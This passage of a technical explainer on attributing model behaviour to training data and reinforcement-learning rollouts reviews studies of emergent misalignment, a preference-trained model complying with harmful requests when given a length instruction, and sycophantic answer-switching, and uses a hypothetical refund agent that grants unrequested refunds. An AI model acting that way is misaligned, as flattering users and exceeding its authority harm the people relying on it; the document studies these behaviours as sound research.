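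Factual and mathematical questions differed most in whether the top 500 documents contained the answer. The researchers found it there for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, but almost never for mathematical questions, even when it was elsewhere among the 5 million documents. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from worked examples and were not retrieving stored solutions. Code was unusually common at both the top and bottom of the rankings for mathematical questions, which suggests that some of it helped and some hurt.

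The researchers tested their scoring method by retraining, but only on fine-tuning data. When they removed the most influential documents from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning set, accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed random documents or those with the most similar gradients. This result was better than the one Li and colleagues got with other influence methods. But nobody removed the documents about slopes from the pretraining data to see whether the model could still calculate a slope.

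*Procedural Pretraining* (January 2026) tested a related idea by changing the training data. Models were trained first on abstract sequences generated by simple algorithms, then on ordinary language, code or mathematics. The first stage improved later pretraining in several domains. This supports the view that models can learn procedures separately from subject matter and reuse them, but it does not show that the documents Ruis and colleagues ranked highly had taught Command R to calculate slopes.

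The top 500 documents lacked the answer for 45% of the factual questions with one model and 70% with the other. Sampling could explain some of this, since 5 million documents are a small part of a pretraining corpus. But Chang and colleagues, who developed TrackStar, searched their model's entire training corpus and still found that the most influential texts often did not state the fact. Many of these texts strengthened general expectations about names or types of answer. For example, texts about other American colleges could make "United States" a more likely response to the prompt about where Carleton College is located.

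In the same study, the keyword search BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding texts that stated the fact. But when the researchers trained the model for one more step on the texts each method had found, TrackStar's texts raised the probability of the correct answer more. This is an intervention, but it measures the effect of training on a text once more, not the effect of leaving it out of training. The gap between stating a fact and influencing the answer narrowed as models grew and were trained on more text. The controlled pretraining experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues also suggest that influential texts need not state the fact, since most of the top-ranked sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects.

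This gap limits what text-matching tools can show. OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of the institute's open OLMo models for long passages that match a model's output word for word. A match shows that the model could have copied the passage, but not that the output would have been different without it, because the same words may appear on hundreds of other pages. Finding no match is also inconclusive, because the search would miss a text that taught the model the same thing in other words. Such a search could find a sentence that the refund agent had copied from a company's published policy, but not the story about the generous hotel manager.

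The studies by Grosse, Ruis, Chang and their colleagues all used models built in 2024 or earlier, with at most 52 billion parameters. Today's leading models are larger and receive far more post-training, so these results are only a guide to what an investigator might find in them.

### Tracing a trait instead of one answer

Averaging over many queries is one way to stop the wording of a single answer from dominating an influence score. Another is to measure influence on something inside the network that represents a general trait, such as a tendency to flatter. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations for responses that show the trait and subtract the average for responses that do not, to get a direction that represents it.

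Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, put such a direction into the influence formula. If $v$ is the direction and $a_\ell(x,\theta)$ the activations at layer $\ell$ for a test input $x$, the target is

$$f(\theta)=v^{\top}a_\ell(x,\theta)$$

A training example then scores highly if giving it more weight would push the activations further in the direction of, say, "evil". The rest of the formula, including the inverse Hessian, stays the same.

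In one test by Kowal and colleagues, a model gave violent advice about revenge and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. They grouped the training data by topic and compared which topics two methods ranked as most influential. With ordinary influence functions, these included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. With Concept Influence, they included historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality, which are more closely related to what made the answer disturbing.

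The paper also derives two faster methods. The vector filter measures only how far a training example's activations point along $v$. Projection difference subtracts the same measurement for the answer the model would have given itself, so an example scores highly only if its activations point much further along $v$ than those for the model's own answer. For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, projection difference 142 seconds and Concept Influence 1,170 seconds, excluding the time needed to fit the Hessian.

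The researchers tested the rankings on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mixtures of sound data and flawed data such as bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematical mistakes. They then removed the top-ranked examples, retrained, and had a language model score the retrained models' answers for evil from 0 to 100.

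Removing the top-ranked examples substantially lowered the score in every setting, and training only on them usually raised it. On the insecure code dataset, training on the full mixture gave a score near 1, while training on only the top-ranked examples gave a score about ten times as high. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the dataset of mathematical mistakes, probably because such mistakes do not resemble evil remarks.

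The effects were smaller on ordinary data. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on a public collection of assistant conversations raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 and its score on MTBench, a test of following instructions, from 38 to 67. When Kowal and colleagues trained on only the 5% of conversations that the vector filter ranked safest, the evil score was 0.8 and the MTBench score was 67. Some of the reduction in the evil score may come from training on less data, since they report that safety got worse as the amount of data increased.

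### A harmful habit that filtering reduced

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied an undesirable behavior that nobody had deliberately trained into the model. OLMo 2 7B, an open model, refused a harmful request but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". The behavior appeared after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

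The method represents both the change in behaviour and each training pair as directions in the network's activations:

$$v_{\text{behaviour}}=\bar a(p,r_{\text{after}})-\bar a(p,r_{\text{before}}),\qquad v_d=\bar a(p_d,r_d^{+})-\bar a(p_d,r_d^{-})$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average activation over an answer, $r_{\text{before}}$ and $r_{\text{after}}$ are the model's answers to prompt $p$ before and after DPO, and $r_d^{+}$ and $r_d^{-}$ are the chosen and rejected answers in pair $d$. All activations come from the pre-DPO model. Xiao and Aranguri averaged the first direction over 150 prompts that triggered the habit, then ranked the pairs by how closely their directions matched this average.

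The researchers found the habit itself by comparing a random sample of user prompts with a random sample of training pairs and grouping those with similar patterns. One group contained harmful prompts that the model had begun to answer, together with training pairs in which the chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused. The developers had used GPT-4o to choose the preferred answers automatically, and in these cases it had evidently picked the wrong one.

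To test whether such pairs caused the habit, the researchers removed the top-ranked pairs from the 378,341 in the dataset and repeated DPO. In another test, they kept the pairs but swapped the chosen and rejected answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses on 120 test prompts. With the original data, 7.63% of responses were harmful.

| How the pairs were ranked | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 switched |
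|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 4.96 |
| Gradients (a method called LESS) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 2.51 |
| Activation directions | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 1.66 |
| Toxicity, judged by a language model | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 3.73 |

Removing 30,000 of the selected pairs cut the rate of the habit by 63%, while removing 30,000 random pairs cut it by 13%. This is strong evidence that the selected pairs contributed to the habit. Small differences between the methods may not mean much, because the random results vary by about 1.5 points with no consistent pattern. The published uncertainty ranges account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs.

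Switching gave the lowest rate, but its effect was less specific to the selected pairs. Switching 30,000 random pairs lowered the rate by 2.67 points, almost half of the 5.97-point fall for the selected pairs. Switching also reduced scores on a school mathematics test from 72.5% to about 68%, whereas removing pairs did not. A developer who wants to repair a model without damaging it would have reason to prefer removal in this case.

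The toxicity judge reduced the habit more than the activation method did when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, but the activation method did better when they removed 12,000 or 30,000. Obviously harmful answers are easy for a judge to detect. The activation method cost about $30 to rank the whole dataset, compared with $500 for the judge, and it did not require anyone to know in advance to look for toxicity.

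### Sycophancy with no sycophantic examples

The same method failed on a different behavior in August 2026. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer a factual question correctly and then switch to a wrong answer when the user objects. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions and followed each with 11 objections, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." OLMo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases before DPO and 32% afterwards.

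The preference data contained about 260,000 pairs. Only 4% had more than one exchange between user and assistant, and a search found 11 in which the user corrected a fact. None of the 11 showed an assistant abandoning a correct answer. Overall, the chosen answers agreed with users slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% compared with 6.4%).

Blank and colleagues then removed the pairs that the activation method ranked highest and retrained the model. Even with 60,000 pairs removed, nearly a quarter of the dataset, the model was no less sycophantic. The method may have missed a small set of examples that causes the sycophancy, but a second experiment makes this less likely. In that experiment, a method designed to find pairs that favour a given trait selected 25,000 pairs for sycophancy. Models trained on these were at most 3 percentage points more sycophantic than models trained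 on 25,000 random pairs.

They found a cause by changing how the developers had produced the data. In about half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, had written the chosen answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, the rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give way under pressure.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Gives way to the user |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
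| DPO on the full dataset | 32% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs only | 35% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs with chosen and rejected swapped | 0.6% |

DPO rewards whatever distinguishes the writer of the chosen answers from the writer of the rejected ones. If model $C$ writes all the chosen answers and model $R$ all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the choices is $\ln\big(p_C(y)/p_R(y)\big)$, where $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the probabilities that each would write answer $y$. A student trained on many such pairs can pick up the difference between the models even when no single pair reveals it. Across 15 students trained with different pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy, so the contrast with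 the rejected answers mattered.

A random 75,000 of the Qwen pairs were enough to produce the full effect. Blank and colleagues infer that a developer could remove over 70% of the dataset without reducing sycophancy. This applies only if the remaining pairs are Qwen pairs, because the other half of the data had a weaker effect. Either way, a developer who kept deleting suspicious examples would lose much of the training set before seeing a benefit. Blank and colleagues recommend drawing the chosen and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic.

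These results cover only student models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy, but they show how an investigator could reach the wrong conclusion about the refund agent. If its developers had consistently preferred answers from a generous model to answers from a strict one, the agent could have learned to give refunds from pairs that never mentioned them. Ranking the dialogues would still produce a list, but deleting the dialogues on it would not stop the refunds.

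### Finding relevant documents and proving they were the cause

A ranking can help an investigator choose which data to read first without showing that the data caused anything. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, an August 2026 study by Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, contains both rankings and causal evidence. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features respond to particular characters or attitudes, such as an assistant told to be evil, and the researchers call these persona features.

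Researchers compared models fine-tuned on harmful advice with models fine-tuned on good advice, and picked out features that had become stronger or weaker. To test whether a feature affected behaviour, they added its direction to the activations of a well-behaved model. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one persona feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature related to the assistant's identity reduced misaligned answers from 23% to under 2%.

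The researchers next looked for documents that could have produced the features. Because the models' pretraining data are not public, they ranked a million web documents from an open corpus by how strongly the text activated each feature. Stories about villains, accounts of domination and sarcastic opinion pieces ranked highest. But a model that has learned about villains from other books will also respond strongly to a villain who was not in its training data. Vetter and colleagues say that the ranking does not establish a causal contribution. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) makes the same point in work on attributing behaviour to rollouts.

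They then fine-tuned models on material from the top-ranked documents. In one version, a language model cleaned up the human-written text while preserving its content and tone. In another, the model used each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. They repeated the second procedure with random documents. The table gives the highest rate of misaligned answers for the human-written text, and the rates of misaligned answers at the highest learning rate for the generated pairs.

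| Fine-tuning data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written text from top-ranked documents | 3.33% | 4.58% |
| Generated pairs based on top-ranked documents | 6.25% | 10.42% |
| Generated pairs based on random documents | 3.75% | 3.96% |

The human-written text did not reliably cause misalignment. In the two cases in the first row, 40% and 32% of the answers were also incoherent, which suggests that the training had impaired the models more than it had misaligned them. The generated pairs had a clearer effect, and those based on top-ranked documents produced more misalignment than those based on random ones. Both the content of the documents and its form therefore seem to matter, but the researchers could not say whether the effect of form came from the question-and-answer format or the language model's writing style.

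The ranking by feature may not account for all of that difference. The researchers took the top 50,000 documents for each feature and used language models to screen them for quality and misalignment before choosing 1,000. Unless the random documents were screened the same way, the screening could explain some of the difference.

Even a perfect result in this experiment would show only that such documents can bring out the behaviour in a model that has already finished pretraining. It would not show whether they created the persona features during the original training. To test that, researchers would have to add or remove such documents during pretraining and see whether the features still formed, which Vetter and colleagues could not afford to do.

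## Why does reinforcement learning change the question?

Influence functions assume that changing one example's weight does not change the other examples. But in reinforcement learning the policy generates its own training data, so a rollout affects the final agent both by changing the policy's parameters and, through that change, by altering the later rollouts it trains on.

Suppose early in training the refund agent gives an unrequested refund in 1% of attempts, and one of these refunds earns a high reward. The update raises the rate to 2%, so the next batch contains about twice as many. If those also earn high rewards, the rate rises again, and by the end of training the log contains thousands of rewarded refunds. An investigator who deletes the first one and retrains on the rest of the log will find almost no change, even though the agent might have produced far fewer of the others if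 the first had never happened.

### Replay and re-collection

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) defines two counterfactuals for this situation. Training has $T$ rounds, which produce the recorded data $z_1,\dots,z_T$, and $F$ measures some behaviour of the final policy. To test the effect of round $t$, Rege sets the weight of its update to zero. Let $\theta$ and $\theta'$ be the final parameters with and without the update.

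The replay counterfactual trains the altered learner on the same later data as before:

$$\Delta_{\text{replay}}=F\big(\theta'(z_{1:T})\big)-F\big(\theta(z_{1:T})\big)$$

The re-collection counterfactual keeps only the data up to round $t$ and lets the altered learner generate the rest. Later rounds involve chance, so it compares two averages:

$$\Delta_{\text{re-collect}}=\mathbb{E}'\big[F(\theta')\mid z_{1:t}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta)\mid z_{1:t}\big]$$

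$\mathbb{E}'$ is the average over the later data that the altered learner would generate, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data that the original learner would generate.

In supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, the next batch of dialogues doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so the averages for both counterfactuals cover the same later data. Rege proves that the re-collection effect then equals the average replay effect. If the order of the data is also fixed, only one continuation is possible, so the two effects are identical.

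In reinforcement learning, the right counterfactual depends on the investigator's purpose. Replay suits a developer who plans to delete some rollouts from a saved log and retrain on the rest. Re-collection is better suited to asking whether the agent would have learned to give refunds if a particular rollout had never affected it.

Freezing the later data can also have side effects, because the altered agent then learns from another agent's choices. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of agents on Atari games. The active agent played and learned, while the passive agent learned from the same data in the same order without playing. The passive agents generally failed to learn what the active ones had learned. Across 57 games, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average.

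In another version, the passive agent started as a copy of a trained agent and learned from games that the frozen original continued to play. The copy still got worse quickly in all but the easiest games. These agents learned Q-values, so the result may not carry over to language models trained with PPO or GRPO. But when an investigator removes hundreds of rollouts and replays the rest, some of the change might come from learning passively rather than from the removal.

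### A two-round example

A bandit problem reduces reinforcement learning to a repeated choice between a few actions, called arms. Rege uses one with two arms. Let $p_t$ be the probability of pulling arm 1 in round $t$, and let the reward $R_t$ be 0 or 1. The update rule is

$$\mathrm{logit}(p_{t+1})=\mathrm{logit}(p_t)+\eta\,w_t R_t\left(\frac{\mathbf 1\{\text{arm 1}\}}{p_t}-\frac{\mathbf 1\{\text{arm 2}\}}{1-p_t}\right)$$

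where $\mathrm{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, $\eta$ is the step size, and $w_t$ is the weight of the update, normally 1. The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for the arm the learner pulled and 0 for the other. Dividing by the arm's probability gives more weight to rewards from rarely chosen arms.

Suppose $p_1=0.5$, $\eta=0.5$, and both arms always pay 1. For example, arm 1 could be a refund and arm 2 a status report, and customers are happy with either. The learner pulls arm 1 first and arm 2 second. The first reward adds $0.5/0.5=1$ to the logit, which raises the probability of arm 1 to 0.73. The second subtracts $0.5/0.27=1.86$ from the logit, which lowers the probability of arm 1 to 0.30.

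Without the first update, the probability is still 0.5 when the second round begins. Under replay the learner again pulls arm 2, which subtracts 1 from the logit and gives a final probability of 0.27. The replay effect is therefore about −0.03.

Under re-collection, the learner chooses its second pull afresh.

| Second pull | Chance, with first update | Final probability of arm 1 | Chance, without first update | Final probability of arm 1 |
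|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Arm 2 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Average | | 0.70 | | 0.50 |

The average final probability falls from 0.70 to 0.50, so the re-collection effect is about −0.20, nearly seven times the replay effect. Some of this difference arises because the recorded second pull was unlikely. The replay effect averaged over both possible second pulls is −0.09. The remaining −0.11 of the re-collection effect comes from the change in the learner's next pull. Without the first update, its chance of pulling arm 1 drops by 0.23, and pulling arm 1 rather than arm 2 raises the final probability by 0.46.

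An investigator has to compare the altered average of 0.50 with the original average of 0.70, not with the 0.30 that the recorded run happened to reach. Comparing it with 0.30 would suggest that suppressing the first update makes arm 1 more likely, when on average it makes arm 1 less likely. An investigator who reruns the altered training several times therefore also needs to rerun the original from the same point.

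Rege proves a general version of this decomposition for influence, the rate at which $F$ changes as the update gets more weight:

$$\mathcal I_{\text{re-collect}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal I_{\text{replay}}\big]+\sum_c \dot Q(c)\,F\big(\theta(c)\big)$$

The sum covers every possible continuation $c$ of the training run, and $\dot Q(c)$ is the rate at which that continuation's probability changes. For a fixed dataset, $\dot Q(c)$ is zero, so only the replay part remains.

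### When the two effects have opposite signs

Rege also proves that the same update can have a negative influence under replay and a positive one under re-collection. In Rege's example, arm 1 starts with a probability of 0.25, and a rewarded first pull raises it to exactly 0.5. In the second round, arm 1 always pays, arm 2 nearly always pays, and the step size is greater than 1. If that step size is 1.5 and arm 2 pays 95% of the time, Rege's formulas give an average replay influence of −0.017 and a re-collection influence of +0.225.

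Replay gives a negative result because the step is so large that the change in the second update more than cancels the gain from the first. Suppose extra weight on the first update raises the probability of arm 1 from 0.50 to 0.51 before the second round, which adds 0.04 to the logit. If the recorded second pull was arm 1, its reward now adds only $1.5/0.51=2.94$ instead of 3. If it was arm 2 and gave a reward, that reward now subtracts 3.06 instead of 3. Either way, the final logit is 0.02 lower. Under re-collection, the extra percentage point matters much more, because the final probability of arm 1 is 0.95 after pulling arm 1 and 0.05 after a rewarded pull of arm 2.

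The paper's main text instead attributes the reversal to an unrewarded pull that steers the learner towards the better arm. That explanation doesn't fit the bandit, where a reward of zero produces no update. The formal proof is unaffected because it uses the rewarded pull described above. That proof needs a second step so large that one reward moves the policy from 0.5 to above 0.88, so it shows that a reversal is possible, but not how often one occurs.

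### What a training log can and cannot reveal

Replaying many possible continuations, instead of only the recorded one, can still fail to recover the re-collection effect. Rege proves that this can happen even when the investigator knows the original probability of every continuation and the altered learner's result on each.

The proof uses a family of environments that differ only in a number $\gamma$. After the first round, the learner's state $\theta$ is 0 if that round's update has its normal weight, and $\epsilon$ if the weight changes by $\epsilon$. In the second round, the environment produces outcome 1 with probability $\sigma(\gamma\theta)$ and outcome 0 otherwise, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The learner's final state is that outcome.

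In the original run $\theta=0$, so both outcomes have a probability of one half, whatever $\gamma$ is. On any fixed continuation, the altered learner ends in the same state as the original, so every replay effect is zero. The replay information is therefore identical for all values of $\gamma$, and no calculation based on it alone can distinguish them. But suppressing the first update ($\epsilon=-1$) leaves the average final state at 0.5 if $\gamma=0$, lowers it to 0.02 if $\gamma=4$, and raises it to 0.98 if $\gamma=-4$.

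Logged data can suffice when the learner affects later data only through its actions, whose probabilities are known. The situations and rewards it encounters may depend on the recorded history but not directly on its parameters. The probability of each continuation then changes by a factor that the investigator can calculate:

$$\Lambda(c)=\prod_{s=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi'_s(a_s\mid x_s)}{\pi_s(a_s\mid x_s)}$$

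Here $x_s$ is the situation in round $s$, $a_s$ is the action, and $\pi_s$ and $\pi'_s$ are the original and altered policies. In the bandit with two equally good arms, the factor is $0.50/0.73=0.68$ if the second pull is arm 1 and $0.50/0.27=1.86$ if it is arm 2. Weighting the altered learner's final probabilities by these factors gives the correct average of 0.50 without any new pulls.

The calculation also requires the exact update rule. Every continuation that the altered learner could produce must have had some chance of occurring originally, and $F$ must be computable from the original data distribution and the final parameters. A developer who trains the refund agent with simulated customers might meet these conditions, because the customers respond to its text and not to its parameters. The approach would fail if the developer tested each checkpoint separately and chose the next tasks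 based on results that were not logged. Rege proves that the effect cannot be recovered when the learner's state influences situations or rewards in an unknown way.

"Suffice" here also means that the distribution of possible logs determines the answer, but a developer usually has only one log. For long runs, the factors can be extreme. If the altered policy made each of 10,000 later tokens 0.1% more likely, the probability ratios would multiply to a factor of about 22,000, and a few such continuations would dominate the average.

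### Small steps and long runs

Replay approximates re-collection well when the steps are small. Rege proves that when the policy's probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the difference between re-collection influence and average replay influence shrinks with the square of the step size. In the example of the two equally good arms, with $\eta=0.05$, the re-collection effect is −0.0249 and the average replay effect is −0.0237, a difference of 0.0012 compared with 0.107 before.

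However, this guarantee weakens quickly as training gets longer. If every step has the same size $\eta$ and $n$ rounds remain, the proof bounds the difference by

$$\frac{L_F}{16c^3}\,(n\eta)^2$$

where $c$ is the policy's minimum distance from 0 and 1, and $L_F$ limits how fast the measured behaviour changes with the policy. If $c=0.25$, $L_F=1$ and $\eta=0.001$, the bound is 0.000004 with one round remaining and 4 with a thousand. A bound of 4 is useless when the quantity of interest is a probability. The true difference could still be small, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

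Feedback between choices and updates can also determine where a long training run ends. In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) proved that the same kind of update, applied indefinitely in a bandit with fixed positive rewards and a single best arm, has a positive probability of settling on any given arm, including the worst. Each rewarded pull makes the same arm more likely next time, so the learner may stop trying the alternatives before it learns that one is better. An early reward could therefore have a lasting re-collection effect. Ordinary policy gradient, which scales the update differently, converges to the best arm, so the risk depends on the algorithm.

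How small a step has to be also depends on the problem. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) finds that with two arms, ordinary policy gradient learns nearly optimally with a step just below the difference between their average rewards. With more arms, the right step can be as small as the square of the difference between the best two. If the two best replies satisfy 90% and 80% of customers, the difference is 0.1 and its square is 0.01. The paper studies learning performance, not attribution, but its results suggest that a two-armed example is a poor guide to which steps count as small when there are more arms.

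### RL-IF

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, developed a way to estimate the re-collection effect without retraining. The method starts from a single record, meaning one action and the state in which the agent took it. Removing one use of that record from an update shifts the parameters slightly, and RL-IF follows this shift through the rest of training. If $z^*$ is the removed record, $\ell$ the training loss and $b$ the number of records in an update, the initial shift is $\frac{\eta}{b}\nabla\ell(\theta,z^*)$. After the $j$-th update of a later round $t$, the shift is

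$$\Delta_t^{(j)}=\Big(I-\frac{\eta}{b}H\Big)\Delta_t^{(j-1)}+B\,\Delta_t^{(0)},\qquad B=-\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_x \nabla\ell(\theta,x)\,\nabla\log P_t(x\mid\theta_t)^{\top}$$

The first part of the sum, the optimization term, uses the Hessian $H$ of the loss, summed over the update's records, to calculate how training on the same later data enlarges or shrinks the existing shift. The second part is the sampling term. In it, $\Delta_t^{(0)}$ is the shift in the policy that collected round $t$'s data, and $\nabla\log P_t$ is used to calculate how much more or less likely that shift makes each record $x$. Multiplying this change by the gradient of $x$ gives the effect on training. The influence of the record being studied on a target $f$ is the dot product of $\nabla f$ with the final shift.

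Suppose a model has one parameter, the shift is 0.010 at the start of a round, the step size times the curvature is 0.1, and $B$ is 0.02. After one update, the optimization term is 0.0090 and the sampling term adds 0.0002.

In practice, Liu and colleagues replace $\log P_t$ with the log-probability of the action given the state. This accounts for how the altered policy would act differently in the recorded states, but not for how it would reach different states. If the refund agent looked up the delivery instead of issuing a refund, the rest of the conversation would change, and the simplified term would not include that effect.

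The researchers prove that over $H$ rounds (here a number, not the Hessian), the sampling term can add at most $e^{\alpha}H^{\alpha}-1$ relative to the optimization term, where $\alpha$ depends on the initial learning rate, the size of the gradients, the curvature, and how strongly the data respond to the policy. With $\alpha=0.01$, the limit is 5.8% after 100 rounds. The proof assumes bounded gradients and curvature, and a learning rate inversely proportional to the number of rounds since the removal. The last assumption matters a great deal because if the sampling term could add 1% in every round, their more general bound would reach 170% after 100 rounds.

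### Does the sampling term improve predictions?

Liu and colleagues tested their scores on Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated walking robots. They trained for two rounds with a version of PPO that replaces clipping with a penalty for moving away from the policy that collected the data. For each of 100 random subsets of 4,096 records, they removed the subset, retrained 32 times with new rollouts from the altered policy, and averaged the results. They computed the LDS from these averages.

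| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| TracIn (gradient dot products) | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF, optimization term only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF, both terms | 0.192 | 0.218 |

The sampling term made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that the optimization term alone often approximates the full method well, and it requires less computation.

These LDS values are low. A rank correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in the ranks. If predicted and measured effects are roughly normally distributed, the method would put two random subsets in the right order about 56% or 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a perfect method might score well below 1, because averaging over 32 training runs doesn't remove all the noise. As reported earlier, EK-FAC had a similar LDS of 0.22 on a small fine-tuned language model.

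Adding this estimate of the sampling effect did not improve the predictions, but with so much of the variation unexplained, that does not show that re-collection hardly matters. The effect could be small over two rounds, or the simplified term could estimate it badly. Retraining on each subset, once with the original later rollouts and once with new ones, would separate these explanations.

The sampling term did seem to help on FrozenLake, a small game in which the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes. Here the researchers removed single records, again over two rounds, and estimated the effects from 256 retraining runs. The average correlation with the measured effects was 0.69 with both terms, 0.46 with the optimization term alone, and 0.54 with TracIn. The last two figures have standard errors of about 0.16, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

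Liu and colleagues also used the learning rate, the curvature and the data's sensitivity to the policy to calculate a rough indicator of how much the sampling effect matters. This indicator was about 18,000 times as large on FrozenLake as on Ant. In the paper, FrozenLake was trained with a learning rate 50 times as high as Ant's and no penalty for moving away from the earlier policy, while Ant had the largest penalty of any environment. A strong penalty probably reduces the sampling effect by keeping the altered and original policies similar.

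### Do the two papers conflict?

Rege recommends comparing attribution methods by specifying what the investigator changes, what happens to the later data, and what the investigator measures at the end. The table does this for several methods, including RL-IF.

| Method or target | What changes | Later data | What is measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out on a fixed dataset | One training example | Independent of the model | Final model |
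| Local attribution for PPO | A record or episode in a recent batch | A short window | A nearby checkpoint |
| Replay | One recorded event | As recorded | Final policy |
| Rege's re-collection target | One recorded event | Generated by the altered learner | Final policy |
| RL-IF | One use of a record in an update | Generated by the altered learner | A stand-in for the final policy's return |

With GRPO, the effect of removing a rollout depends on whether it is removed before or after the advantages are calculated. In the earlier group of four rollouts, only the refund earned a reward, so the other three had advantages of −0.58. Setting the refund's update weight to zero leaves those advantages unchanged. Deleting the refund before calculating the advantages leaves three rewards of zero, so the remaining advantages are also zero and those rollouts no longer affect the policy either.

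RL-IF and Rege's target both let the altered learner generate new data, so they address much the same question, and their results are compatible. Rege shows that the difference between replay and re-collection can be large in some settings but must be small when steps are small and few. The Ant and HalfCheetah tests had a learning rate of 0.0001, a penalty on policy changes, and only one further round in which a removed record could affect data collection. Given Rege's theorem, one would expect the sampling effect there to be small. The FrozenLake test used larger steps, and its result is also consistent with Rege's findings.

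Neither paper shows what happens over a full training run. The settings for Ant specify 500 rounds, and a small sampling effect in each round could accumulate or cancel out. Liu and colleagues say the sampling term need not always be smaller, and they leave open when it dominates. They also trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to produce less toxic text, but they used only the optimization term to select data, so that experiment doesn't show whether the sampling term matters for language models.

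Replay is probably most misleading for rare behaviours, because an early success can determine whether the behaviour appears in later rollouts. Removing random subsets, as the LDS does, hardly tests this. For the refund agent, a better test would suppress the first few rewarded refunds, continue training with new rollouts, and compare the final refund rate with the rate in several unaltered continuations from the same checkpoint.

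### Harmful in the short run, helpful in the long run

The effect of a rollout also depends on how much later in training the investigator measures it. Liu and colleagues show this in LunarLander, a game in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land gently. They estimated the influence of the same records over different horizons, meaning how many training rounds they carried the effect forward. Some records that stabilised the lander looked harmful over a short horizon but improved its behaviour over a longer one. Other records looked helpful at first and harmful later. Short-horizon scores also tended to overestimate the long-term value of records from late in an episode.

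Such reversals can occur even without new data, because later updates start from different parameters and can change a record's apparent value. In a separate test, the researchers kept all later rollouts fixed and compared scores with the measured effects of removing individual records over one to five rounds. TracIn's scores correlated well with those effects over one round but not over longer horizons, while RL-IF's correlation declined slowly.

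A rollout that encourages the refund agent to check the order history might lower customer satisfaction at first, because the extra step delays the reply. Several rounds later, once the agent has learned to use what it finds, the same habit might prevent mistaken refunds. A developer who filtered rollouts by their effect on the next update would discard this one, even though it would have helped to correct the behaviour under investigation.

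## Can current methods find the rollouts that taught a behaviour?

In PPO, a record's effect on later batches of data is hard to trace, but the batch it belongs to stays fixed during a round of updates. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore ask only how each record contributed to the update made from its batch.

### Scoring records within one PPO round

Their score applies TracIn to a single round. If $z_i$ is a record and $f$ the target, the score is

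$$I_i=\sum_{j}\nabla f(\theta_j)\cdot\nabla L^{\text{PPO}}(\theta_j,z_i)$$

where the sum covers the update steps that used $z_i$. $L^{\text{PPO}}$ is the objective that PPO increases, so a positive score means that training on the record pushed $f$ up.

Hu and colleagues use two targets. The action target is $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, the log-probability of one action in one situation. For the refund agent, this could be the refund call after the question about the delayed shipment. The return target measures whether the policy is getting better at its task:

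$$f^{\text{return}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[\hat A(s,a)\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

The average covers the actions in the batch, and $\hat A$ is the estimated advantage. The target rises when better-than-expected actions become more likely. It stands in for the true expected return, which would require new rollouts to estimate, and those estimates would vary a lot from one set of rollouts to the next.

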